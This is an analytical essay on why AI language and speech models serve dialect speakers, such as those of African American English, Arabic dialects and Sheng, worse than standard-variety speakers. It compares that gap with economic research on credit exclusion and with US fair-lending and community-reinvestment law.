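Arabic speakers grow up with a regional dialect and learn Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and government, mostly at school. *Arab Voices* (2026) tested 14 speech models. The lowest error rates were 10% for the standard variety, 35% for the Arabic of Sanaa in Yemen, and 71% for the main Iraqi dialect. Part of the difference may arise because dialects have no official spelling, so a reasonable transcript can still count as wrong.

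Results for text vary more. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) found substantial losses in dialect across 19 open-weight models. But *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (2026) tested how well a model called Jev sorts texts by topic and found an average gap of only 0.35 points between the standard variety and dialect, too small to distinguish from zero. A small gap can also mean that a model does poorly in both. In the same study, a model called Jais scored 20% on questions about banking in the standard variety and 17% in dialect.

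Swahili has less text than either language, and its speakers also use it in different ways. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) found that models made disproportionately many errors on answers containing local ethnic vocabulary or Sheng, which young people in Nairobi use and which mixes Swahili, English and other languages. A Kenyan firm could learn little from a good score in Standard Swahili about how well a model would handle messages from customers who write this way.

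### Scarce text and the filters that remove it

Defenders of the missing-data view can reply that AAE text is scarce even though English text is plentiful. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 public, mostly English corpora with a classifier, which labelled at most 0.18% of the documents in any of them as AAE. Even that figure is too high, because native speakers found identifiable AAE in fewer than half of the labelled documents they checked. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The checkers thought about half of the texts that did contain AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

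But a small share of English can still be a lot of text. Dolma, one of the corpora, has 3.1 million documents labelled as AAE. If only a quarter were genuine, there would still be nearly 800,000, about fifteen times the number Kakugo looked for when choosing low-resource languages. AAE also shares most of its vocabulary with standard English. Scarcity is probably part of the cause, but it can't fully explain why a model that has learned the grammar makes mistakes on an arithmetic problem.

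Developers also discard some of the AAE they collect. A filter used to build the C4 corpus removes pages that contain words from a list of offensive words. By Deas and colleagues' counts, it removed 37% of the documents labelled as AAE but less than 8% of all documents. They also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to discard AAE than standard English.

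Quality filters are optional. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), Dolma and RefinedWeb were built without one, and researchers still don't know when such filters help. In each, 0.12% of documents are labeled as African American English (AAE), compared with 0.07% in C4 and 0.03% in FineWeb, an English corpus. These corpora differ in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

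Removing the filters would not be enough. Most of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of ordinary conversation in African American English (AAE) than tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. Deas and colleagues therefore suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. A developer who wanted natural AAE would have to pay people to record or write it.

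### Raters, tests and averages

The evidence about raters is mixed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which could teach a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. Earlier work by Mire and colleagues found reward models biased against AAE, while of the ten reward models in Yang's study, some favored AAE and others were biased against it. Outsiders can't say how much raters contribute to dialect speakers' worse results without knowing who a firm's raters are and what instructions they get.

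The evidence about tests is stronger. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the technical reports on their speech systems, and only 12 accounted for different accents. Mainstream American English was always included. Widely used tests of language models also contain little or no AAE, and Deas and colleagues argue that this gives developers little reason to keep it in their training data.

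Even a test that includes a dialect may hide it in an average. Suppose that 2% of a model's English questions are in AAE and that its score on them is 3 points lower. Closing that gap completely would raise the average by only 0.06 points. A change that helped everyone else by 0.1 points and cost AAE speakers another 3 would still look like progress:

0.98 × 0.1 − 0.02 × 3 = +0.038.

A firm that tunes for the average customer in this way may not notice the effect.

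A firm's market incentive to support a language or dialect depends on how much revenue that support would add. Danish, which Apple added to its AI features in 2025, can bring in customers who could not use the product before. AAE has about five times as many speakers, and the median income of Black households in the United States is $56,490, which is below the national figure of $80,610 but far above incomes in most of the world. But most AAE speakers already use the product in English, so serving them better may add little revenue. A radio station that ignored Black listeners lost an audience, but an AI firm that serves AAE speakers poorly may lose almost no customers if its rivals have the same fault.

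### Decisions and habits

| Cause | Decision or habit | Evidence that would tell |
|---|---|---|
| Little dialect text | Scarcity is neither, but leaving it that way may be a decision | Whether the firm ever worked out the cost of recordings or new writing |
| Filters | Mostly habit | Whether anyone measured what the filters removed before keeping them |
| Raters and tests | Mostly habit | Whether the gap shrinks once the firm tests the dialect |
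| Tuning for the average | Often a commercial decision | Release rules, scores for each group, and estimates of added revenue |

Outsiders can see very little of this. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of ten filters for English web text, found that developers sometimes don't describe their filtering, or describe it too vaguely for others to reproduce it exactly. A university could still test a filter's effect by training two models that differ only in whether the filter had removed part of their text. If the model trained without the filter did better in AAE and no worse in standard English, using the filter would look like a habit that harms AAE speakers without helping other customers. If it did worse in standard English, a firm that kept the filter would be favoring the majority of its customers over a minority.

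Another way to tell whether firms overlooked a gap or chose to leave it is to look at what they do once they know about it. Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft have had public evidence of the gap since 2020, when Koenecke and colleagues published their results. If those firms have since closed it, they had probably overlooked it, but if they measured it and left it, they chose to. Törnberg's results on names suggest that developers can reduce or even reverse a bias when outsiders are checking for it. Legal risk may add to that pressure, since a neutral rule that harms a protected group can count as disparate impact.

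High costs do not convincingly excuse every part of the problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open-weight models, and all of them gave standard English continuations a higher probability, even after text in African American English (AAE). The team reduced this tendency without retraining by adjusting the models' internal calculations as they ran. This worked about twice as well as the best alternative they tried and largely preserved the models' standard English. They measured which wording the models favoured, but did not show that the models then answered AAE speakers' questions more accurately.

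### Asking speakers to switch

A firm could reply that AAE speakers can use standard English, as many do at work every day. They may also switch without thinking about it when they write to a chatbot, in which case tests that ask every question in AAE overstate how often its speakers get less accurate answers. Many speakers also don't want a chatbot to talk like them. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated chatbots lower the more AAE features the chatbots used. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) found that models asked to write AAE often misused its grammar and filled invented life stories with poverty and crime. A model that understands AAE but answers in standard English would suit many users better.

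Still, dialect speakers have to make the effort to switch to the standard variety. If rewording a question takes 20 seconds, rewording ten a day takes about 20 hours a year. These speakers also pay full price for the product. Mojarad and Tang cite research in which African Americans changed how they spoke so that software would recognise their speech, and felt that the technology was not made for them.

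Switching to the standard dialect often doesn't help with speech recognition. Choosing standard words would not have closed the gap in 2020, because the gap was just as large when speakers said identical phrases, and few people can change their accent at will. People also can't switch when they don't know that a model will process their writing. An employer may run an old message or a job application through one, and the writer will never learn that the wording counted against them.

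The software could convert the dialect into standard English instead, which would shift the work from the speaker to the firm. But Pan and colleagues cite work in which a significant gap remained even when the model was asked to rephrase the question in standard English first. A translation can also lose meaning, for example by turning "he be working" into "he is working".

Arabic speakers with the least schooling are the least able to switch to the standard variety, because most speakers learn it at school. They may also have the fewest other places to take a medical or legal question.

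## What research on credit exclusion adds

Economists have asked for decades why lenders turn some customers away, and have considered much the same two explanations. Lenders may know too little about some borrowers or earn too little from them. Lending is easier to study than AI because American credit bureaus keep loan and payment records for most adults, while AI firms publish almost nothing about what they spend on each language.

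### Why lenders refuse people

Redlining means refusing service to a whole neighbourhood, regardless of who applies. A teacher with a steady salary could be denied a mortgage because of her address. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US federal agency that refinanced mortgages, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities and coloured the lowest grade red. Its surveyors recorded residents' race and gave almost every Black neighbourhood the lowest grade.

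Historians disagree about how much the maps mattered. Price Fishback and colleagues point out that the agency had made most of its loans before it finished the maps. They put more blame on the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages from 1934 and told its valuers to mark down racially mixed areas. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder compared areas on either side of the maps' borders and found that home ownership and house values were lower on the lower-graded side for decades.

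One reason a lender could redline an area is prejudice, which Gary Becker defined in 1957 as a willingness to give up profit to avoid dealing with a group. Suppose a lender accepts white applicants with up to a 10% chance of default but Black applicants only up to 6%. A rival could make money by lending to Black applicants whose risk falls between 6% and 10%, so Becker expected competition to gradually reduce prejudice. His theory also suggests a test. If lenders are prejudiced, Black borrowers who barely qualify should default less often than white borrowers who barely qualify.

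A lender without any prejudice may still treat groups differently if it can't judge individuals well, which economists call statistical discrimination. The lender combines an applicant's score with the average for the applicant's group:

estimate = *w* × score + (1 − *w*) × group average,

where *w* = variation in true risk / (variation in true risk + variation in the score's errors).

When the score is less reliable, *w* is smaller and the group average counts for more. Edmund Phelps (1972) emphasised differences in the group averages, while Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain (1977) emphasised differences in reliability. Either difference can lead a lender to refuse an applicant. In this invented example, three applicants have the same score and the lender requires an estimate of at least 720.

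| Applicant | Score | *w* | Group average | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 740 | 0.8 | 700 | 732 | Approve |
| Lower group average | 740 | 0.8 | 620 | 716 | Refuse |
| Less reliable score | 740 | 0.4 | 700 | 716 | Refuse |

An unreliable credit score hurts applicants who are likely to repay and helps those who aren't, because it pulls everyone's score towards the average. American law forbids lenders to use race in this way, but a thin file, meaning a credit record with too little history to predict repayment well, can have a similar effect.

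Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss (1981) explained why lenders may refuse people willing to pay a higher interest rate. In a simple example, half of a lender's applicants always repay, the other half repay 80% of the time and otherwise pay nothing, and the lender can't tell them apart. At 12% interest everyone borrows, and a $1,000 loan brings back $1,008 on average. At 20% the safe borrowers drop out, and the average falls to $960. A lender without enough money for everyone therefore earns more by keeping the rate at 12% and turning some people away, which is called credit rationing. A lender may also exclude a whole group if no interest rate would make lending to it profitable.

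### How reliable credit scores are

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, estimated how much unreliable credit scores contribute to the gaps in American mortgage approvals. They linked 50 million people's credit records from 2009 to 2017 with property deeds, information on lenders and a marketing dataset. They inferred from names and addresses who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and counted applicants in the bottom quarter of estimated income as low-income.

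A refused applicant has no mortgage to repay or default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the next two years. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan. They measured a score's accuracy as the chance that it ranks a random person who kept up with payments above a random person who defaulted. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

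| Applicants | Accuracy of the credit score |
|---|---|
| Higher-income | 0.868 |
| Low-income | 0.787 |
| Non-minority | 0.863 |
| Minority | 0.805 |

Blattner and Nelson tested whether the scoring formula fits the majority well but other people badly. They built their own models from the records of about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 variables. They trained a separate model for each group and also tried weighting the groups equally in a shared model. Neither method meaningfully narrowed the gap.

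The contents of the files mattered much more. Accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Minority applicants were also about twice as likely to have a serious default on record, which made their future payments harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file by length of history, past defaults and whether they had held a mortgage. Differences in the mix of files explained 46% to 53% of the gaps in accuracy. That range covers all three features, so thin files alone explain less.

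Most of the remaining gap in accuracy was among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans did not reduce the gap. Blattner and Nelson suspect that these applicants' incomes are less steady, which would make a first default hard to predict even with a complete credit file.

### What better information would change

Blattner and Nelson estimated the effect on approvals by modelling a lender that combines the credit score with everything else it knows, gives more weight to the more reliable information, and approves applicants whose expected risk is low enough. They also needed the default rate among borrowers whom lenders only just approve, which they estimated using the timing of government examinations of banks' lending in poorer areas, because banks approve more loans shortly before an examination. For example, if a bank makes ten extra loans and has three extra defaults,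 the default rate among those extra borrowers is 30%.

The actual rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. The kind of prejudice Becker described should make the minority rate lower, so this test gives no sign of it. But the test covers only refinancing loans in the poorer areas where the examinations apply.

They estimate that the errors in minority applicants' scores were typically 2.2 times as large as those in other applicants' scores. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of the rest. In the model, making the scores equally reliable raised minority approvals by 8 percentage points and closed about half of the approval gap. Slightly less than half of that gain came from fewer mistaken refusals.

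For low-income applicants, whose approval rate was also about 35%, the same change added only 0.8 points. With better scores, lenders could also identify some people they had been wrong to approve, which offset part of the benefit. This estimate is less certain than the one for minority applicants, because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to low-income applicants. Still, poor information seems to explain much of the exclusion of minority applicants but very little of the exclusion of low-income ones.

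In Blattner and Nelson's model, the remaining half of the minority gap mostly reflects a higher average risk of default, which may itself come from less secure jobs, lower wealth or discrimination by employers, so it isn't a measure of prejudice. The model also can't test whether lenders avoid borrowers who would earn them less, such as by turning away a small borrower because a large one is worth more, because it leaves out interest rates and profit margins and assumes perfect competition.

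Their method is more useful for studying AI than their figure of one half. They changed the quality of the information and held everything else constant. A comparable experiment for languages would be to train a model on Danish text cut down to the amount available in Irish.

### Better formulas and missed payments

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, dispute the finding that better formulas can't help. They trained a model on the kind of information ordinary scores use, taken from a million households' files from 2004 to 2015. Accuracy on the same measure rose from about 0.85 to 0.91. The ordinary score put 41% of people in the wrong risk category. The new model improved accuracy most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled thin files and past defaults better.

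Differences between the two studies could explain their disagreement. Blattner and Nelson's models were only about as accurate as the existing credit score, so a more accurate model might have helped. They also studied mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy studied borrowers in general. Albanesi and Vamossy's data recorded borrowers' postcodes but not their race, so their result for minority borrowers is less certain. A similar example in AI is Telugu, whose token premium fell sharply when OpenAI changed its tokenizer's vocabulary.

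Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) present a larger challenge to the thin-file account in *Credit Access in the United States*. They linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people, so they did not have to guess anyone's race. About 91% of Americans had a credit file by age 30, with little difference between groups, and young adults of all groups opened accounts at similar rates. Average scores still differed widely, at 719 for white and 621 for Black Americans.

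Missed payments explained most of that difference. By age 30, 73% of Black and 36% of white Americans had a payment at least 90 days late on file, most often for a phone, television or energy bill. The scores even understated the difference in later repayment. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black and 47% of white borrowers fell seriously behind in the next four years.

Income and wealth accounted for at most 10% to 35% of the gaps in missed payments. Bakker and colleagues also compared people who had moved between counties at different ages as children. They concluded that where people grow up, which a bank can't change, causes at least half of the differences between hometowns.

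These results make it unlikely that fuller credit files alone would remove most of the difference in scores between groups. They don't contradict Blattner and Nelson, who asked how well scores distinguish good payers from bad ones within a group, because a score can be unreliable for individuals in a group that also misses more payments on average.

### How a refusal keeps a file thin

A person with a thin credit file is more likely to be a good borrower whom the lender can't recognise. If the lender refuses, the person has no new loan to repay and the file stays thin, so the next lender has the same reason to refuse. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", meaning that past exclusion keeps affecting scores after its original cause has gone. Even an immigrant who never missed a payment abroad starts with a thin file, because American lenders generally can't see foreign records.

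There is good evidence that thin credit files make scores less reliable, and reasonable evidence that unreliable scores lead to refusals. Blattner and Nelson did not track how refused applicants' files developed, so the full loop, in which refusals keep files thin, is an inference. Bakker and colleagues found that the gap between Black and white Americans' average scores is 95 points at age 25 and 92 at age 60. This fits a loop that maintains the gap but not one that widens it, and repeated missed payments could produce the same pattern.

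The effects of credit exclusion may also pass from parents to children. Braxton, Chikhale and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational Mobility and Credit*, linked parents' credit reports to their children's later careers and found that children whose parents had more access to credit went on to earn more.

A lender can break the loop by lending to people it knows little about. In Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), Blattner suggests that banks lend to some applicants with low scores "and see who pays", as some financial technology firms already do. The lender learns from every loan but loses money on borrowers who default.

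### A similar loop in AI

In AI, poor service in a language could mean few users, and few users would mean little usage data and little revenue, leaving the firm with less means and less reason to improve the service. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out when such a loop would develop. For each group of users, they assume that

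users next round = users now × share who stay + new users.

The share of users who stay falls as errors rise, and the firm retrains its model each round on data from those who remain. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and equally good service. Chance differences gave one group slightly more weight in training, and the model adapted to that group. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the other group.

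The balance breaks down if improving the model for one group makes it sufficiently worse for another and users leave quickly when they meet errors. Languages meet the first condition only partly, because training in one language often helps in others. Dialects and languages that compete for capacity in a small model are more likely to meet it.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested whether poor service drives people away. They trained simple autocomplete programs on tweets in AAE and standard English, mixed in different proportions. One thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets with a program's help and said whether they would keep using it. With ordinary training, about 70% of those given AAE tweets said yes. With a method that gives more weight to the examples a program handles worst, about 85% did, and satisfaction among those given standard English tweets fell only slightly.

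Small differences in retention can lead to large differences in the number of users. If 100 new people arrive each round, the number of users settles at 100 / (1 − share who stay), which is 333 if 70% stay and 667 if 85% stay. But the workers retyped other people's tweets and only stated what they would do, and these programs were far simpler than a current chatbot.

Data on actual use suggest a weaker link. Misra and colleagues found that language had only a small and uncertain effect in their country comparison, and their *Measuring AI Diffusion* found no sign that internet users in the least connected countries use AI less than others.

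One reason may be that people switch languages instead of giving up. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who mainly used English was larger than the share of the population estimated to know it. Languages in which models scored below about 65% on a standard exam, even Arabic, generally appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. Models averaged 41% on that exam in African languages, which were almost absent from the conversations.

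Daepp and Slaughter sampled up to 250 users from every country, so a shortage of Africans can't explain that absence. Africans were using the chatbot in other languages. A firm could therefore have many customers in Nairobi and still collect almost no Swahili data, which means poor service is more strongly linked to missing data than to missing customers.

But they may have switched for reasons other than the models' poor quality. In two thirds of the countries, most users in the sample came mainly for schoolwork, and many African schools teach in English or French. A Kenyan student with homework set in English would write about it in English however good the chatbot's Swahili was. The study also left out anyone with fewer than five conversations, so it missed people who tried the chatbot in their own language and soon gave up.

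It is unclear how much the missing conversations harm the model. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that a firm retrains only on its users' data, but large language models learn mostly from web text and other collections. Developers can still learn from conversations what people ask and where answers fail, but no firm publishes enough about its training for outsiders to measure how much this improves the model.

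Having few users clearly means little revenue. The central claim of the segment-choice explanation is that low revenue then reduces investment, and only the firms' accounts could confirm it. However strong this loop is, it has not kept quality low in every language. Claude's scores in Yorùbá rose greatly between 2024 and 2026, though Yorùbá speakers had probably supplied few conversations and little revenue.

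A firm may not notice the loop if it tracks only average results. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) explains that overall accuracy can rise as a badly served group leaves. Suppose a speech system is 95% accurate for 900 users and 70% accurate for another 100, for an average of 92.5%. If half of the smaller group stops using it, the average rises to 93.7%, although the system is no better for anyone.

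### Branches, insurance and customers with limited English

Bank branches have high fixed costs, so banks tend to close those that bring in little business. The economist Hoai-Luu Nguyen (2019) studied branch closures that followed mergers of large American banks. These closures had little to do with how each neighbourhood was doing. Lending to small businesses nearby fell by about a tenth and stayed low for up to six years, even where other banks remained. A branch manager's knowledge of local firms is hard to replace once the branch has gone. An AI firm that dismisses its Amharic raters could lose knowledge in the same way, but it would keep the text and tests they had produced.

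Insurance is closer to lending, because some customers cost more than others. But differences in cost don't always explain differences in price. In 2017 ProPublica and *Consumer Reports* compared car insurance premiums with claims in four American states. Some insurers charged as much as 30% more in mostly minority postcodes than in other areas where accidents cost them about the same. The industry disputed the method. The token premium more clearly explains an AI provider's extra charge for Odia, though the provider chose the vocabulary that creates the premium.

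Bank customers with limited English are the closest match to AI users whose languages are poorly served. About 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well". A Vietnamese speaker among them may have an excellent credit record but be unable to read a mortgage contract or question a charge by phone. The bank has to translate documents and hire Vietnamese-speaking staff, and these costs depend on the language, not on how likely the customer is to repay. As with AI products, customers may discover the gap only after they have committed, because a bank may translate its advertisements and sign-up page but handle complaints only in English.

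### Where the comparison fails

A lender can lose far more on an unprofitable customer than an AI provider can. The mortgages in Blattner and Nelson's data averaged slightly more than $200,000. Blattner and Nelson assume that a lender loses 40% of the loan in a default, or about $80,000. If a good loan earns $2,000, one default cancels the profit on 40 of them. By comparison, a business that runs a customer-support chat in Odia pays about 2.5 cents for the tokens at GPT-5's list price. An unprofitable user costs the provider very little, and the provider can limit use or raise the price immediately.

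Millions of people can use the same AI model, whereas money lent to one borrower is unavailable to another. Answering a question in Amharic takes some computing power, which can be scarce when chips are in short supply, but it doesn't use up the model. Credit rationing of the kind Stiglitz and Weiss described therefore has no close equivalent in AI. Charging Amharic speakers more might drive many of them away, but it would not leave the firm with customers who fail to pay.

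AI firms still face some risks. People who pay a flat fee can use more computing than they pay for, especially in languages that need many tokens. A model that nobody has tested in Amharic may give dangerous medical advice, and the firm could face lawsuits or bad publicity. The risk of harmful advice is a reason to test the model, which is a fixed cost, or to restrict certain uses. It doesn't make each additional Amharic speaker a financial risk the way each additional borrower is for a lender.

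Missing information also has different effects in lending and AI. A lender uses a credit file to decide whether to serve someone, and refusal can protect a person who would have defaulted. An AI developer uses Swahili text to make the product itself. AI firms rarely refuse Swahili speakers but give them worse answers, which are harder for the customer to recognise than a rejection letter.

A fuller credit file mainly helps the person it describes, so lenders would have to fill millions of thin files one at a time. By contrast, a good collection of Swahili text can improve a model for all 95 million speakers, and its owner can share it with other developers.

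## Legal duties to serve, and whether they would fit AI

Banks, lenders and telephone companies have long had legal duties towards customers they might otherwise neglect. Most of these laws predate chatbots, so few bind AI developers directly, but economists have had time to study what the older ones achieved. US regulators and courts have weakened several of these laws since 2025.

### Discrimination without intent

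The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age, national origin and several other traits. For almost 50 years, its detailed rules, Regulation B, included an "effects test" that covered disparate impact, or harm to a protected group from a neutral practice. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, quotes the old wording, which allowed a practice that did such harm only if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

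Suppose a bank uses an AI model to rank customers' written requests for more time to repay, and the model ranks requests in African American English (AAE) below the same requests in standard English. Under the effects test, it would not matter whether anyone at the bank had thought about race. The bank could reply that the model saves money, but the bank would still lose if another model did the job as well without ranking AAE requests lower.

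Enforcement of this kind can change prices. *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market* (Alexander Butler, Erik Mayer and James Weston, 2023) found that minority borrowers paid about 0.7 percentage points more interest on car loans than similar white borrowers. The gap shrank by nearly 60% after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, began a campaign against it in 2013. The campaign relied on disparate impact, and Congress cancelled the bureau's guidance on these loans in 2018.

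In November 2025 the bureau proposed removing the effects test. It adopted the change in CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, and the bureau argues that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). NCLC replies that Congress modelled the act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had read similar words to cover effects, and that Congress amended the act several times without objecting to the test.

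The rule is now before two federal courts. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026 but did not ask the court to block the rule temporarily. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second suit, filed on 29 October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August. Borrowers can still bring such claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some states' laws.

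Critics of disparate impact object that it makes firms liable for ordinary business decisions. Its defenders can point to the exception for business need, which largely determines what the test could do for AI. A firm that has correctly calculated that improving its Amharic would lose money can plead cost. A firm that has never tested its model in Amharic has no good defence, since a cheap improvement may be available. The test therefore applies more easily to exclusion that results from habit than to exclusion that is profitable. Some exclusion may not be profitable. Rouzer cites an estimate that American financial firms would take in $2 billion more a year if Black customers had the same access to their products as white customers, though that figure is revenue, not profit.

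These laws mostly bind the business that uses a model. A bank has duties as a lender and a shop has duties as an employer, but a company that sells chatbot subscriptions is neither to its customers. The federal law on public accommodations covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment. But in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that the supplier could be liable as an agent of the employers that used the software. An AI version of the effects test could bind developers directly, or it could leave the duty with banks and employers and rely on them to demand better models.

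### When language stands in for a protected trait

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not list language as a protected trait, so a customer who claims language discrimination has to tie it to national origin or race. That link is strongest when a firm singles people out by language. In 2014 the CFPB and the Justice Department accused Synchrony Bank of excluding customers from debt-relief offers if they had asked for letters in Spanish or had an address in Puerto Rico. The bank agreed to provide a total of $169 million in relief to about 108,000 people.

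Bilingual customers have a weaker case. In *Garcia v. Gloor* (1980), a Texas lumber store had dismissed a bilingual salesman for speaking Spanish at work, and a federal appeals court sided with the store because he could have chosen to speak English. An AI firm could make the same argument about a bilingual customer who gets worse answers in Spanish. The argument fails for people who know no English, and it is weaker for speech recognition, since few people can choose their accent.

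African American English is tied more closely to one protected group, though many Black Americans don't speak it. In 1979 a federal judge ordered the school board of Ann Arbor, Michigan, to help its teachers take account of pupils' "Black English" when they taught reading. But the judge relied on a law about language barriers in schools, and that law doesn't cover software.

Under the new Regulation B, a neutral criterion counts as discrimination only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and someone designed or applied it to help or harm people with that trait. A model that handles African American English badly because of its training data would almost never meet this condition. A discount for Spanish speakers might, if its purpose was to favour people of a particular national origin.

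The rule also narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. Regulators had used the ban against lenders that kept branches and advertising out of Black neighbourhoods. The ban now covers only statements and images, and encouraging one group does not count as discouraging another. A bank that advertised its AI assistant only in English would face little legal risk under the ban.

In May 2025 the CFPB also withdrew its guidance on serving customers with limited English, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statement, published in January 2021, encouraged lenders to serve these customers and explained how they could add languages in stages without breaking the law. Two months before the withdrawal, President Trump had made English the country's official language by executive order and revoked a 2000 order on access to federal services for people with limited English.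 Lenders may still offer services in Vietnamese or Spanish, but they now have less guidance on how a regulator would judge adding languages in stages.

### Duties to serve an area

A lender can obey every anti-discrimination law and still do no business in a poor neighbourhood. The Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) of 1977 therefore gives banks a positive duty to help meet the credit needs of the communities where they operate, including low- and moderate-income areas. *The Effectiveness of the Community Reinvestment Act* (Getter, 2015) explains that federal regulators examine how well each bank does so, publish a rating, and consider that rating when the bank applies to merge or open a branch. The CRA sets no quotas, and a bad rating does not bring a fine.

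Studies disagree about how much the Community Reinvestment Act achieves. Ding and Nakamura (2020), in *Don't Know What You Got Till It's Gone*, used a 2014 change that altered which Philadelphia neighbourhoods counted towards banks' ratings under the act. In neighbourhoods that lost their status, lenders covered by the act made over 10% fewer home-purchase loans. Lenders not covered by it replaced about half of the lost loans.

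Conway, Glaser and Plosser (2023), in *Does the Community Reinvestment Act Improve Consumers' Access to Credit?*, looked at what people borrowed, whoever the lender was. They used a national sample of credit records going back to 1999 and made three comparisons:

- areas just below the income limit for eligibility with areas just above it;
- neighbouring blocks on either side of a boundary;
- the same areas before and after their eligibility changed.

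None showed a significant effect on household borrowing. The two studies are compatible if banks mainly take business from other lenders or buy loans that others have already made. In American Banker's *The CRA Has Little Impact On Household Credit. Can Regulators Change That?* (2023), Kevin Hill of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, which campaigns for the act, blames loan purchases and wants regulators to give banks less credit under the act for them.

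The act may do more for people with little credit history. In *The Effect of the Community Reinvestment Act*, Muñoz and Butcher found that from 2004 to 2012, residents of eligible areas were more likely to have a credit record and a valid score than residents of very similar areas that did not qualify. Even so, the national evidence suggests that the act has had more effect on which lender people use than on how much they can borrow.

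The Community Reinvestment Act has also given banks a reason to leave lower-income areas, because a bank's duties under it apply where it has branches. *Branching Out Inequality*, by Cespedes, Jiang and colleagues, finds that banks close branches in these areas to escape those duties. The paper compares banks on either side of a threshold in the rules. Banks that had more to lose by breaking the rules closed more branches once lenders outside the act had moved in, and lending to small businesses fell. The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, argues that the growth of online lenders strengthens the case for repeal. That growth could equally support extending the duty to those lenders, as Massachusetts has done for mortgage companies.

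Under a 2023 rule meant to address online lending, federal regulators would have examined large banks' lending in places where they made many loans but had no branch. A Texas court blocked the rule before it took effect, and the three agencies responsible proposed to rescind it (Federal Reserve, *Agencies issue joint proposal to rescind 2023 Community Reinvestment Act final rule*, 2025). Two of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), asked the court on 31 July 2026 to strike the rule down as it applied to them, according to Orrick's *FDIC, OCC propose CRA reforms following vacatur motion on 2023 rule* (2026). The two agencies argue that the Community Reinvestment Act does not allow them to assess retail lending outside the areas where a bank has physical premises. The Federal Reserve is working on a separate repeal.

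Banks follow Community Reinvestment Act rules from 1995, which the OCC and FDIC want to loosen. According to Covington's *The 2026 OCC/FDIC Community Reinvestment Act Proposal* (2026), the asset threshold for the full set of tests would rise from about $1.6 billion to $10 billion, and about 80% of the banks that the two agencies supervise would face only a lending test. Comments closed on 13 October.

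An AI company has no branches, so a law modelled on the act would need another way to decide which communities a firm must serve. A regulator could count the speakers of each language in each country where the firm has many users. Counting the languages people use with a chatbot would miss Swahili speakers in Nairobi who write to it in English. Only the largest developers would need to take part, since many smaller companies build on their models. Banks can already ask regulators to judge them by a plan with its own measurable goals instead of the usual tests. A developer might similarly commit to halving its error gap in Swahili within two years and receive a public rating at the end.

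### Four branches for one

India once imposed a much blunter duty. From 1977 to 1990, its central bank let a commercial bank open a branch in a place that already had one only if it opened four in places that had none. Banks opened about 30,000 rural branches during the wider expansion. Robin Burgess and Rohini Pande tried to measure the expansion's effect on poverty in *Do Rural Banks Matter?* (2005), which is difficult because banks normally prefer places that are already growing.

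Burgess and Pande noticed that while the rule was in force, from 1977 to 1990, rural branches grew faster in the states that had started with fewer banks. Before and after that period, branches grew faster in the states that had started with more. They used these two reversals to isolate the part of the expansion that the rule had caused, and concluded that this part significantly reduced rural poverty and raised output outside farming.

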